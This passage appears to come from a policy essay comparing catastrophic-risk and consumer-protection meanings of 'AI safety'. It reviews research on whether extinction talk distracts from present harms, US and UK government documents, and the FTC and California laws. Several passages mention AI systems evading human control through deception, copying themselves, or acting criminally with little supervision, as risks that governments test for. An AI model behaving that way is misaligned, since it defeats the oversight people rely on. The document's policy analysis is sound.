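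Psychologists had already studied a similar idea about climate change, the "finite pool of worry", which holds that people can only worry so much, so a new threat pushes out an old one. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little sign that the pandemic had reduced concern about climate change, which people still rated a bigger threat than COVID-19. But *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of what troubles young people, describes the evidence as mixed. Some studies found that worry, online discussion and attention to news about the climate fell during the pandemic.

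### Headlines about doom, bias and benefits

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the most direct test of the individual version. The two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in all, and preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plans. Study 1 ran in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, Study 2 in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 in June with 4,800 Americans. Nobody could take part twice.

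Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate dangers such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and the control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in how sensational they sounded.

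Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome "or be capable of causing" it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up an outcome's chance with its size, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely the outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. Study 3 used all three questions.

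The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the ratings. A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values upwards because they were testing dozens of hypotheses, some of which would seem to be confirmed by chance.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
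|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
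| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms also rose, but only one of those increases was statistically significant after adjustment.

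The exception is the drop of 0.42 in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought that present harms mattered less, as the distraction hypothesis predicts. The drop just misses the threshold, and it is the largest change on any ten-point scale in the table. Study 3 repeated the question with more people and found a small rise. Its coefficient and unadjusted P value imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a drop as big as the one in Study 2 looks unlikely. However, Study 3 had no British participants, so if the drop came mainly from the British half of Study 2, nobody has retested it.

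All groups rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and thought AI was more capable of causing them. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are much more concerned about present harms, but they did not ask participants how worried they were. People may rate biased decisions as more likely than extinction simply because biased decisions already happen. Participants also rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about the same, which is odd if they were picturing the end of humanity. This suggests that many people will put almost any serious harm near the same point on a ten-point scale.

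The article's title makes a stronger claim than its results support. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that people can discuss distant dangers without necessarily becoming less alert to present ones. The experiments support that claim.

The experiments cannot show what happens after months of such coverage. Participants read five headlines in one sitting and answered questions straight away, and Hoes and Gilardi did not contact them again. By 2024 most participants, including those in the control group, had probably already come across warnings about extinction. Outside the experiments, readers see all kinds of alarming stories side by side and choose which to open, whereas each participant saw only one kind and had no choice.

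Rating scales also don't require trade-offs. A person can rate both fraud and extinction a nine, but has limited time to campaign against them. Hoes and Gilardi collected some measures closer to a real choice, including a ranking of risks and a chance to sign a petition for responsible AI, but their published article concentrates on the three ratings.

### Making people choose

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, did force people to choose. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans messages about AI and asked which would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. There were 18 messages, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four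 randomly selected messages. This method, which pollsters call maximum difference scaling, stops people from calling everything important. Each person saw any given message about three times.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Scores for the three messages about children varied least, so that theme seems to work regardless of wording. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

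Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for ways to get the public to act on AI risk, and the others work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They believe in the extinction threat, but recommend that campaigns stop leading with it and build support for strict AI rules by talking about jobs and families. Their belief makes the result more credible in one way, because people who fear extinction had no obvious reason to want to find that nobody responds to it. But they also had a strategy to recommend and wrote the messages themselves, which are reasons for caution.

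Their summary goes further than their test. They present jobs, unstable relationships and mental health as the subjects that raise public concern, but mental health was one of the weak themes. One message lowered its score: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what’s even real anymore." Without that message the theme averages zero, because people picked its other two messages as best about as often as worst. Since one badly received message could change a whole theme's score, the low score for existential risk may also be partly due to the three messages chosen for it. The evidence that relationships raise concern comes mostly from an earlier Seismic survey in five countries, in which 60% worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs, the top theme, but rarely connected the danger to politics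 and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues say extinction messages failed because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers that have no link to their own experience. The message test did not separate these explanations, but the scores fit some better than others. Weapons of mass destruction are also a reminder of death, yet they scored better than existential risk. People have seen pictures of what such weapons do but not of a machine takeover, which favours the explanation from experience. The difference in scores also means that mass casualties, one half of the catastrophic-risk sense of "AI safety", are easier to campaign on than the other half, loss of control.

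The ranking does not show whether any of the messages would get someone to sign a petition. The test had no control group, and people are poor judges of what would persuade them. It also predates the public arguments of autumn 2026, and YouGov has since found that more liberals fear extinction than in 2023. If the result still holds, it is some evidence against the individual version of the distraction hypothesis, since a message that most people find uncompelling is unlikely to drive out their other worries. The test does not show whether the same message works on ministers.

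### Whether institutions were distracted

Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) make the fullest academic case for the institutional version of this argument in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*. Most of them worked at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. They argue that two international efforts of 2023, Britain's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, prioritized speculative catastrophe, creating a "visibility gap" around documented harms. To fill the gap, they reviewed 167 papers and sorted the harms to individuals, society and the natural world into 14 categories.

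Domínguez Hernández and colleagues reviewed academic papers and showed that research on present harms was plentiful in 2023, so scholars at least had not been distracted. They did not establish a gap between that research and what the summit and the G7 discussed, because they took the narrow focus of both as their starting point without counting the topics either covered.

According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, disinformation and child abuse material, but that catastrophe could not be ruled out.

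Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) argues that because resources are shrinking, policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time on urgent harms. It welcomes the 2025 Paris summit's move away from existential risk. But its advice to wait depended on the claim that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research at the level of an ordinary human technician. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its agents had completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. Resources are still limited, but existential risk no longer looks remote enough to put off.

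Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rewrote the distraction hypothesis as a formal argument:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation, lets companies frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to write bills about future AI.
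2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.
3. So talk of existential risk distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is over whether the premises are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it has happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did rise to $25.2 billion, nearly eight times the 2022 figure, but they think ChatGPT more likely caused both the investment and the fear. Executives are prominent in the debate, but academics and politicians also signed the extinction statement, and Swoboda and colleagues attribute the executives' prominence to the power and money they already had. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, usually played risks down. As for politicians, California's governor, Gavin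 Newsom, signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, which addressed mass-casualty risks.

Premise 2 depends on attention being zero-sum, so that more attention to one danger means less for another. Swoboda and colleagues doubt this, because a large danger with many causes gives people a reason to look at smaller dangers too. They concede that some trade-offs are real. Someone worried about bias may want developers to remove toxic text from their training data, while someone worried about extinction may consider that useless and want the effort to go elsewhere. They conclude that the distraction claims are "largely unsupported".

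Their analysis usefully separates claims that critics tend to run together, but it requires critics to prove all four effects, which is more than they need. Bills about future AI would be a distraction if they took up even part of the time that legislators had for AI. The California example also shows only that laws on present harms passed, not how many would have passed without SB 1047. Risto Uuk, one of the seven philosophers and researchers who wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter.

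Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on a comparison that Grunewald made in late 2023. Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and was closer to the camp that fears extinction, looked for signs that present harms had lost attention or support since the spring. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Google searches for algorithmic bias and for most AI ethics researchers and organisations held steady or rose, and well-known critics such as Bender and Meredith Whittaker gained Twitter followers faster than before. Donors also kept giving. The Ford Foundation had given the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021, and in August 2023 gave it $1.33 million over three years.

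This evidence is now dated, and it was never strong. It covers about eight months, and foundations often take that long to approve a grant. ChatGPT had also raised general interest in AI, so present harms could have gained attention in absolute terms while their share of it fell. Grunewald tried to control for this with a statistical model of the search data, which showed a moderate fall in interest in copyright and little effect on most other subjects. The model assumed that nothing else was affecting several kinds of search at once, which is hard to believe of 2023. Nobody appears to have repeated the count of grants since.

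Some critics have changed their minds about whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticizing AI hype, said after Hoes and Gilardi's article appeared that he had been wrong about this, and had thought so for more than a year. He considered the public and the coalitions that influence policy separately, and believed that neither had been distracted.

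Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, accept that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple effect on individuals, but say it does not settle how institutions set agendas, distribute money, choose experts or direct regulators. A summit has a fixed number of sessions and a legislative committee a fixed number of hearings, so even an official equally worried about every risk must leave some out. Swoboda and colleagues accept that Britain's summit emphasised existential risk, but argue that international meetings suit global dangers, just as climate summits discuss warming and leave air pollution to national governments. That is a fair defence of one summit, provided that national governments do address the other harms.

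*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent data on which AI risks the American government addresses. It covers 684 federal documents about AI, proposed and enacted, from January 2020 to January 2026. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had scored each document on how fully it dealt with 24 kinds of risk. Security flaws, unreliable systems and failures of governance came up most often. Environmental damage, the devaluing of human work and dangers from many AI systems interacting came up rarely. MIT found a similar order in the larger collection these documents come from, with privacy also among the five most common risks and the welfare of AI systems among the five least common.

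Officials wrote most about whether systems are secure, reliable and private, which is close to the consumer-protection sense of "AI safety". They hardly mentioned far-off possibilities such as AI welfare, but the environmental and economic harms that many critics of extinction talk care about also ranked near the bottom. These results don't quite match what either camp would predict, and the figures don't show why. Hung and colleagues pooled six years of documents, and testing whether talk of catastrophe distracted officials from present harms would require comparing the shares before and after the spring of 2023.

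Most documents that mentioned a risk gave it no more than a few sentences. Hung and colleagues also compared the coverage with ratings from 272 experts, who considered finance and healthcare highly vulnerable to AI risks. Those sectors got less attention than national security and public administration. The collection mostly leaves out general laws that apply to AI without being about it, so this gap may not reflect neglect. For example, ordinary lending law already applies to a bank that rejects people using a biased model, so officials may have seen less need to write a new document about it.

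## What governments have called AI safety

Hung and colleagues counted the risks American officials wrote about, but their figures don't show which ones the officials considered safety problems. The wording of individual documents gives a better idea. Since 2023 the American and British governments have used the word "safety" for several different lists of harms, and each has removed the word from the name of an office it set up to study those harms.

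### Biden's order of October 2023

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence". An executive order instructs federal agencies and needs no vote in Congress. Biden began by warning of fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and risks to national security, and then set out eight principles.

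Only one of the eight principles is mainly about safety. Biden wrote that AI "must be safe and secure", which he said meant testing systems before use and dealing with their most pressing security risks, in fields such as biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Consumers, workers, civil rights and privacy each have their own principle. Biden put fraud under the consumer principle, so under his scheme the call that deceived Sharon Brightwell would have been a consumer problem. But he let the subjects overlap. Under safety he also promised labels for AI-generated content, and under consumer protection he warned that mistakes by AI in fields such as healthcare and transport could "jeopardize safety or rights".

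Biden's demands on companies were much narrower than his list of harms. They mostly concerned the makers of "dual-use foundation models". Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and works in many contexts. It also performs very well, or could easily be made to, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples of such tasks:

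- making it much easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks
- evading human control through deception

All three belong to the catastrophic-risk sense of "AI safety". The makers of these models had to tell the government about their training plans, their protections against model theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a system to find its flaws.

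Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners also had to report computing clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second. Running at its theoretical top speed, such a cluster would take 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to train a model at the general threshold. The government would therefore have known about most machines that could train such a model in a few weeks. A voice-cloning tool needs far less computing power, so its maker would have had nothing to report.

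Biden told agencies to protect consumers by enforcing existing law and adopting appropriate safeguards against fraud, bias and loss of privacy. He asked more of the companies with the largest models because no existing law covered them.

### Two definitions in one week

At Britain's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the text of the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They acknowledged that AI posed significant risks in housing, employment, health, justice and other parts of daily life, and called fairness, privacy and bias "critically important". But they used the phrase "particular safety risks" only for the most capable models, by which they meant risks from misuse, loss of control, cyberattacks and biotechnology.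 Their agenda for further work covered only these models, and they left the everyday harms to existing international bodies.

The British government opened its AI Safety Institute the same week. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave its mission as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, quoted I. J. Good's remark that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously. The institute's first tests would check whether models helped people build weapons or commit cybercrime, how well safeguards held up, and whether a model could deceive its operators or copy itself. Its staff would also study effects on society, including biased output, privacy harms and discrimination.

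But the institute focused on the most advanced models, which supports part of Alondra Nelson's complaint about Britain. Its staff would probably have tested a new chatbot for discrimination, but not the older software a bank uses to approve loans. The institute also had no regulatory powers, and its founders said it would never certify a system as "safe".

Vice President Kamala Harris offered a broader definition at the American embassy in London on 1 November. In the White House's *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she described cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons as threats that could endanger humanity's existence. She then asked whether the harm was not also existential for an elderly man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, a young father whom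 police wrongly jail because of biased facial recognition, and a democracy flooded with disinformation. She said governments had to address "the full spectrum of AI risk" to define AI safety.

To make this argument, Harris used "existential" for anything that ruins a person's life. This made it easier for people who cared about present harms to see the debate as including their concerns. But a definition that covers every risk from AI doesn't help officials choose what to test first. Harris also left out the danger that AI might escape human control, which Biden had included in his order two days earlier.

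Her announcements used "safety" in both senses. She promised a national safety reporting programme for unsafe AI in hospitals, and soon afterwards said that developers would have to submit AI safety tests to the government. She also announced an American AI Safety Institute. According to the White House fact sheet *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), released the same day, the institute would evaluate dangerous capabilities and write technical guidance on watermarks, privacy and algorithmic discrimination.

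Fraud against the elderly appears in this fact sheet but not in the speech. The administration planned a virtual hackathon at which companies would build AI to detect and block robocalls, particularly those using cloned voices. Harris didn't raise harm to children in either text.

According to a Reuters report carried by RNZ (2023), British officials denied that the American announcements bothered them. One source in the technology department said, "We would obviously prefer it if guests didn't leave early."

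### What happened to the summits

Later hosts dropped "safety" from the titles of their summits. France held an AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India held an AI Impact Summit a year later. In Paris, US Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris declaration. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports the British government's explanation that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and didn't address "harder questions" about national safety. The British government wanted more discussion of serious dangers at the summit, whereas Vance thought there had been too much. Their refusals therefore don't show that the two governments agreed about AI risk.

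The *International AI Safety Report*, which came out of the Bletchley summit, kept the word "safety". The countries there had agreed to a "State of the Science" report on advanced AI, and Britain asked Yoshua Bengio to chair the writing group, with advisers from the countries represented. The report was meant to summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations. It could cover both meanings of "AI safety" more easily than a regulator could, because its purpose was to review the evidence, not to decide which companies should do what.

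### Britain's institute becomes a security institute

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in Britain's new Labour government, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, days after the Paris summit, and announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the new name would reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, including on stopping abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children.

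Kyle gave two reasons for the change. He wanted to protect Britain from people who would use AI against it, and he expected public confidence in AI to make people more willing to use it, which would help the economy grow. On the same day he announced an agreement with Anthropic to look for uses of AI in public services. Fortune (2025) compared his tone with calls to be less risk-averse about AI. Ten days later he repeated the security explanation in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the MP who chaired the Commons science committee (Kyle, 2025).

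Kyle also insisted that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. These claims are hard to reconcile with the institute's founding paper, in which bias and discrimination were among the things the institute would test. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who set up the institute, had also said it would study "social harms like bias and misinformation". Hogarth may have been describing what his staff spent most of their time on, but the institute's official remit did shrink. The promise not to focus on free speech did not narrow the remit, because free speech had not been one of the institute's four test areas.

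Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" about the removal of bias as a focus. He thought it could leave a range of harms unaddressed and that inaction might turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics.

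Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, warned in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute* that superficial checks might clear frontier models for military use before they were ready. She argued that data extraction and hacking made these models a danger to national security, and wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships. Her criticism is harder for the government to answer than the complaint about bias, because she accepts its aim of protecting the country but doubts that its method will work.

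Kyle kept fraud and child sexual abuse, which harm ordinary people, as well as weapons, so the renaming was not simply a victory for catastrophic risk over consumer protection. He dropped the subjects that AI ethics researchers study. He also left loss of control off his list of examples, though it had been one of the institute's four test areas.

### America's institute loses both words

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to a note to the US Code on CustomsMobile. A few days later he ordered officials to review every policy and regulation that agencies had adopted under Biden's order, and the Federal Register (2025) published his instructions on 31 January. The American AI Safety Institute survived this review, but the Commerce Department renamed it in June.

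Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre would evaluate and strengthen American innovation while making sure that commercial systems met national security standards. The announcement uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name.

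CAISI's staff run unclassified tests of AI abilities that might threaten national security, under voluntary agreements with developers. The department told them to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". They also have to evaluate rival countries' systems, check them for backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to get in) and study how widely people adopt foreign AI. They are supposed to protect American technology from foreign regulation that the department regards as burdensome.

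CAISI's list still includes two of the three dangers in Biden's definition of a dual-use model, help with weapons and help with cyberattacks. It omits the third, evading human control, perhaps because officials did not consider it demonstrable. The guidance on discrimination and privacy that Harris had promised is also gone.

Reactions to the new name depended on which part of the old institute people valued. Paulo Carvao (2025) of Harvard's Kennedy School thought it revealed a change in national priorities, from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI rules, was more relaxed and welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (quoted in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Both readings fit the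 task list, which kept testing for weapons and cyberattacks but added defending American companies against foreign regulators, an odd job for a testing body.

In June 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) drafted a bill that would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" in the same standards agency. The proposed name uses "security", the same word Kyle chose.

### A regulator that declined to define the term

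The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American law against unfair and deceptive business practices. In January 2025, in Lina Khan's last weeks as chair, its staff published a blog post on AI and consumer harm. They wrote that AI safety "means different things to different people" and warned readers not to expect a definition. The staff called extinction "well beyond the FTC's immediate concerns", but added that AI was not exempt from existing law and described cases to illustrate this.

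In one case, the FTC alleged that a facial recognition system used by Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, falsely flagged customers as shoplifters, particularly women and people of colour. It alleged that the company had not taken reasonable steps to test the system's accuracy before using it, and did not track false matches afterwards. The staff also described a competition for ways to detect and stop the misuse of voice cloning, and a new rule against impersonating businesses and governments.

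Other cases concerned false advertising. The FTC had acted against Evolv Technologies over its claims for an AI security scanner, and against companies that promised customers AI tools for making money. It had also challenged apps that claimed to detect melanoma. In a privacy case, it accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant indefinitely by default.

The staff declined to define "AI safety", but their list gives most of a definition, because nearly everything on it belongs to the consumer-protection sense of the term. They were describing their agency's job, which is to protect people who buy and use products, and they didn't deny that AI might cause a catastrophe.

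The post disappeared from the FTC's website in August 2025. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI*, which follows a report in Wired, says that the agency removed at least three AI posts by Khan's staff in a few months. The agency had already deleted more than 300 posts in March. Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts* reports that the agency gave no explanation. An unnamed FTC source told Wired that the deletions raised "serious compliance concerns" under federal laws on records and open data. Under Biden, the agency's leaders had kept guidance they disagreed with on the website and added warning labels to it.

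The new leaders may have been removing Khan's work whatever it said, and not because they had stopped caring about consumers. In another of the deleted posts, Khan's staff argued for letting the public examine the trained parameters of AI models, a position close to the one in Trump's own AI Action Plan.

The change in enforcement policy matters more than the blog. In the Action Plan, the administration told the FTC to review past investigations and orders that might "unduly burden AI innovation". Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen said the plan was "written by Big Tech". In December 2025 the FTC's two remaining commissioners, both Republicans, cancelled an order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant.

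*In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains the dispute. Rytr's software could write customer reviews, and some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them. Khan's FTC had argued that the feature had little or no legitimate use and gave customers the means to deceive others. Rytr had accepted a ban on selling it. The new leadership replied that the complaint did not allege that Rytr had deceived anyone, that the tool was inherently deceptive, or that the company knew of any deception. It also said that Khan's staff had not shown substantial injury to consumers. The commissioners reasoned that almost every tool has both legal and illegal uses, and that pencils and typewriters can also produce false advertisements.

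That argument applies to much more than fake reviews. A voice-cloning tool also has lawful uses, so the FTC would find it harder to hold the seller responsible for a scam like the one in Florida unless the seller knew about the fraud or had made false claims. The commissioners have a point that Khan's FTC had not documented any harm to a shopper. In cases of voice-cloning fraud, though, investigators could show both victims and losses.

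The FTC still pursues consumer cases about AI. On the day it cancelled the Rytr order, it warned ten companies about possible breaches of its rule on reviews. It was also using its power to demand information to investigate how AI businesses advertise, handle data and keep their products safe. Lawyers at Hogan Lovells describe this as evidence that the agency still gives priority to "AI safety" in the consumer sense, although its commissioners serve the same administration that removed "safety" from the institute's name.

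### Loss of control returns to the British agenda

The British AI Security Institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. Its stated mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Its staff test models for help with cyberattacks, among other things. The institute reports on its website that the leading open models, whose parameters anyone can download, match the cyber abilities of the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The staff have also published a large study of how chatbots persuade people, a subject that the founding paper listed under effects on society, so some of the older, broader work has evidently continued since the change of name.

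Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. They also point out that it has no legal power to make companies share models and depends on their goodwill. This is a serious weakness for a body that ministers increasingly rely on for warnings.

British ministers began to talk openly about loss of control in the autumn of 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (12 October 2026) describes plans to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human oversight, and to prepare for serious incidents involving AI agents. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told companies not to release a system if they could not control its risks.

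On 30 November Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, quoted a letter from the institute to a parliamentary committee. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute's staff thought AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, though they remained "highly uncertain". They wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that they knew of no reliable evidence that the techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They also believed that AI able to improve itself without human involvement had come a lot closer in recent months.

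Burnham made "AI safety" the top subject for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact. He said people should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check developers' work. He also wanted the public to be confident that AI was a force for good and out of the hands of "bad actors". He did not mention bias, privacy or fraud.

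Twenty-one months after Kyle removed "safety" from the institute's name, the word was back at the centre of British policy, now mainly in its catastrophic sense. Burnham also connected it with daily life by citing a cyberattack that had forced services offline at Britain's work and pensions department the week before. The speed and nature of the attack suggested to him that the attackers had used AI, though investigators had not finished their work. If he was right, an ability that the institute tests for on national security grounds had already disrupted services for people who claim pensions and benefits.

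The table compares the harms that officials named in each document. A "yes" means only that they mentioned the harm, whether or not they called it a safety problem. It doesn't show how much money or staff time they gave it.

| Document | Weapons or cyberattacks | Loss of control | Fraud | Harm to children | Bias | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
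| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| British institute's first test areas, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harris's speech and fact sheet, November 2023 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| FTC staff post, January 2025 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| British renaming, February 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Ruled out | No |
| American renaming, June 2025 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
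| Burnham's G20 plan, November 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |

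## What the laws cover under each meaning

Unlike an official list of harms, a law has to specify which harms count, who must act and what happens to those who don't. American states have mostly written separate laws for the two meanings of "AI safety", while the European Union covers both in a single act.

### From a duty of care to a duty to publish

California's SB 1047 was the most ambitious attempt to write the catastrophic-risk sense into American law. Its text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), part of an online archive of AI legislation, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. The bill aimed to prevent four kinds of "critical harm":

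- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for
- harm on the same scale from a model that acted with limited human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable gravity

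Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build a way to shut it down quickly and write a safety protocol. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. Outside auditors would have checked their compliance every year. The attorney general could have sued for damages and for a penalty of up to 10% of the computing cost of training for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

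Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but thought a model's size was a poor guide to its danger. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so would have imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

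Newsom's complaint about where AI is used fits consumer protection better than catastrophic risk. Even a small program can ruin a loan applicant's plans if a bank uses it to make lending decisions. But a chatbot sold for writing emails might still help someone design a pathogen, so its intended use is a poor guide to the worst harm it could do. His point about smaller models is stronger, because the number of operations used to train a model doesn't directly measure its danger.

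Yet a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and does not consider where a model is used. The threshold therefore cannot have been a decisive objection. SB 53 differs from SB 1047 far more in the burden it places on companies. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53.

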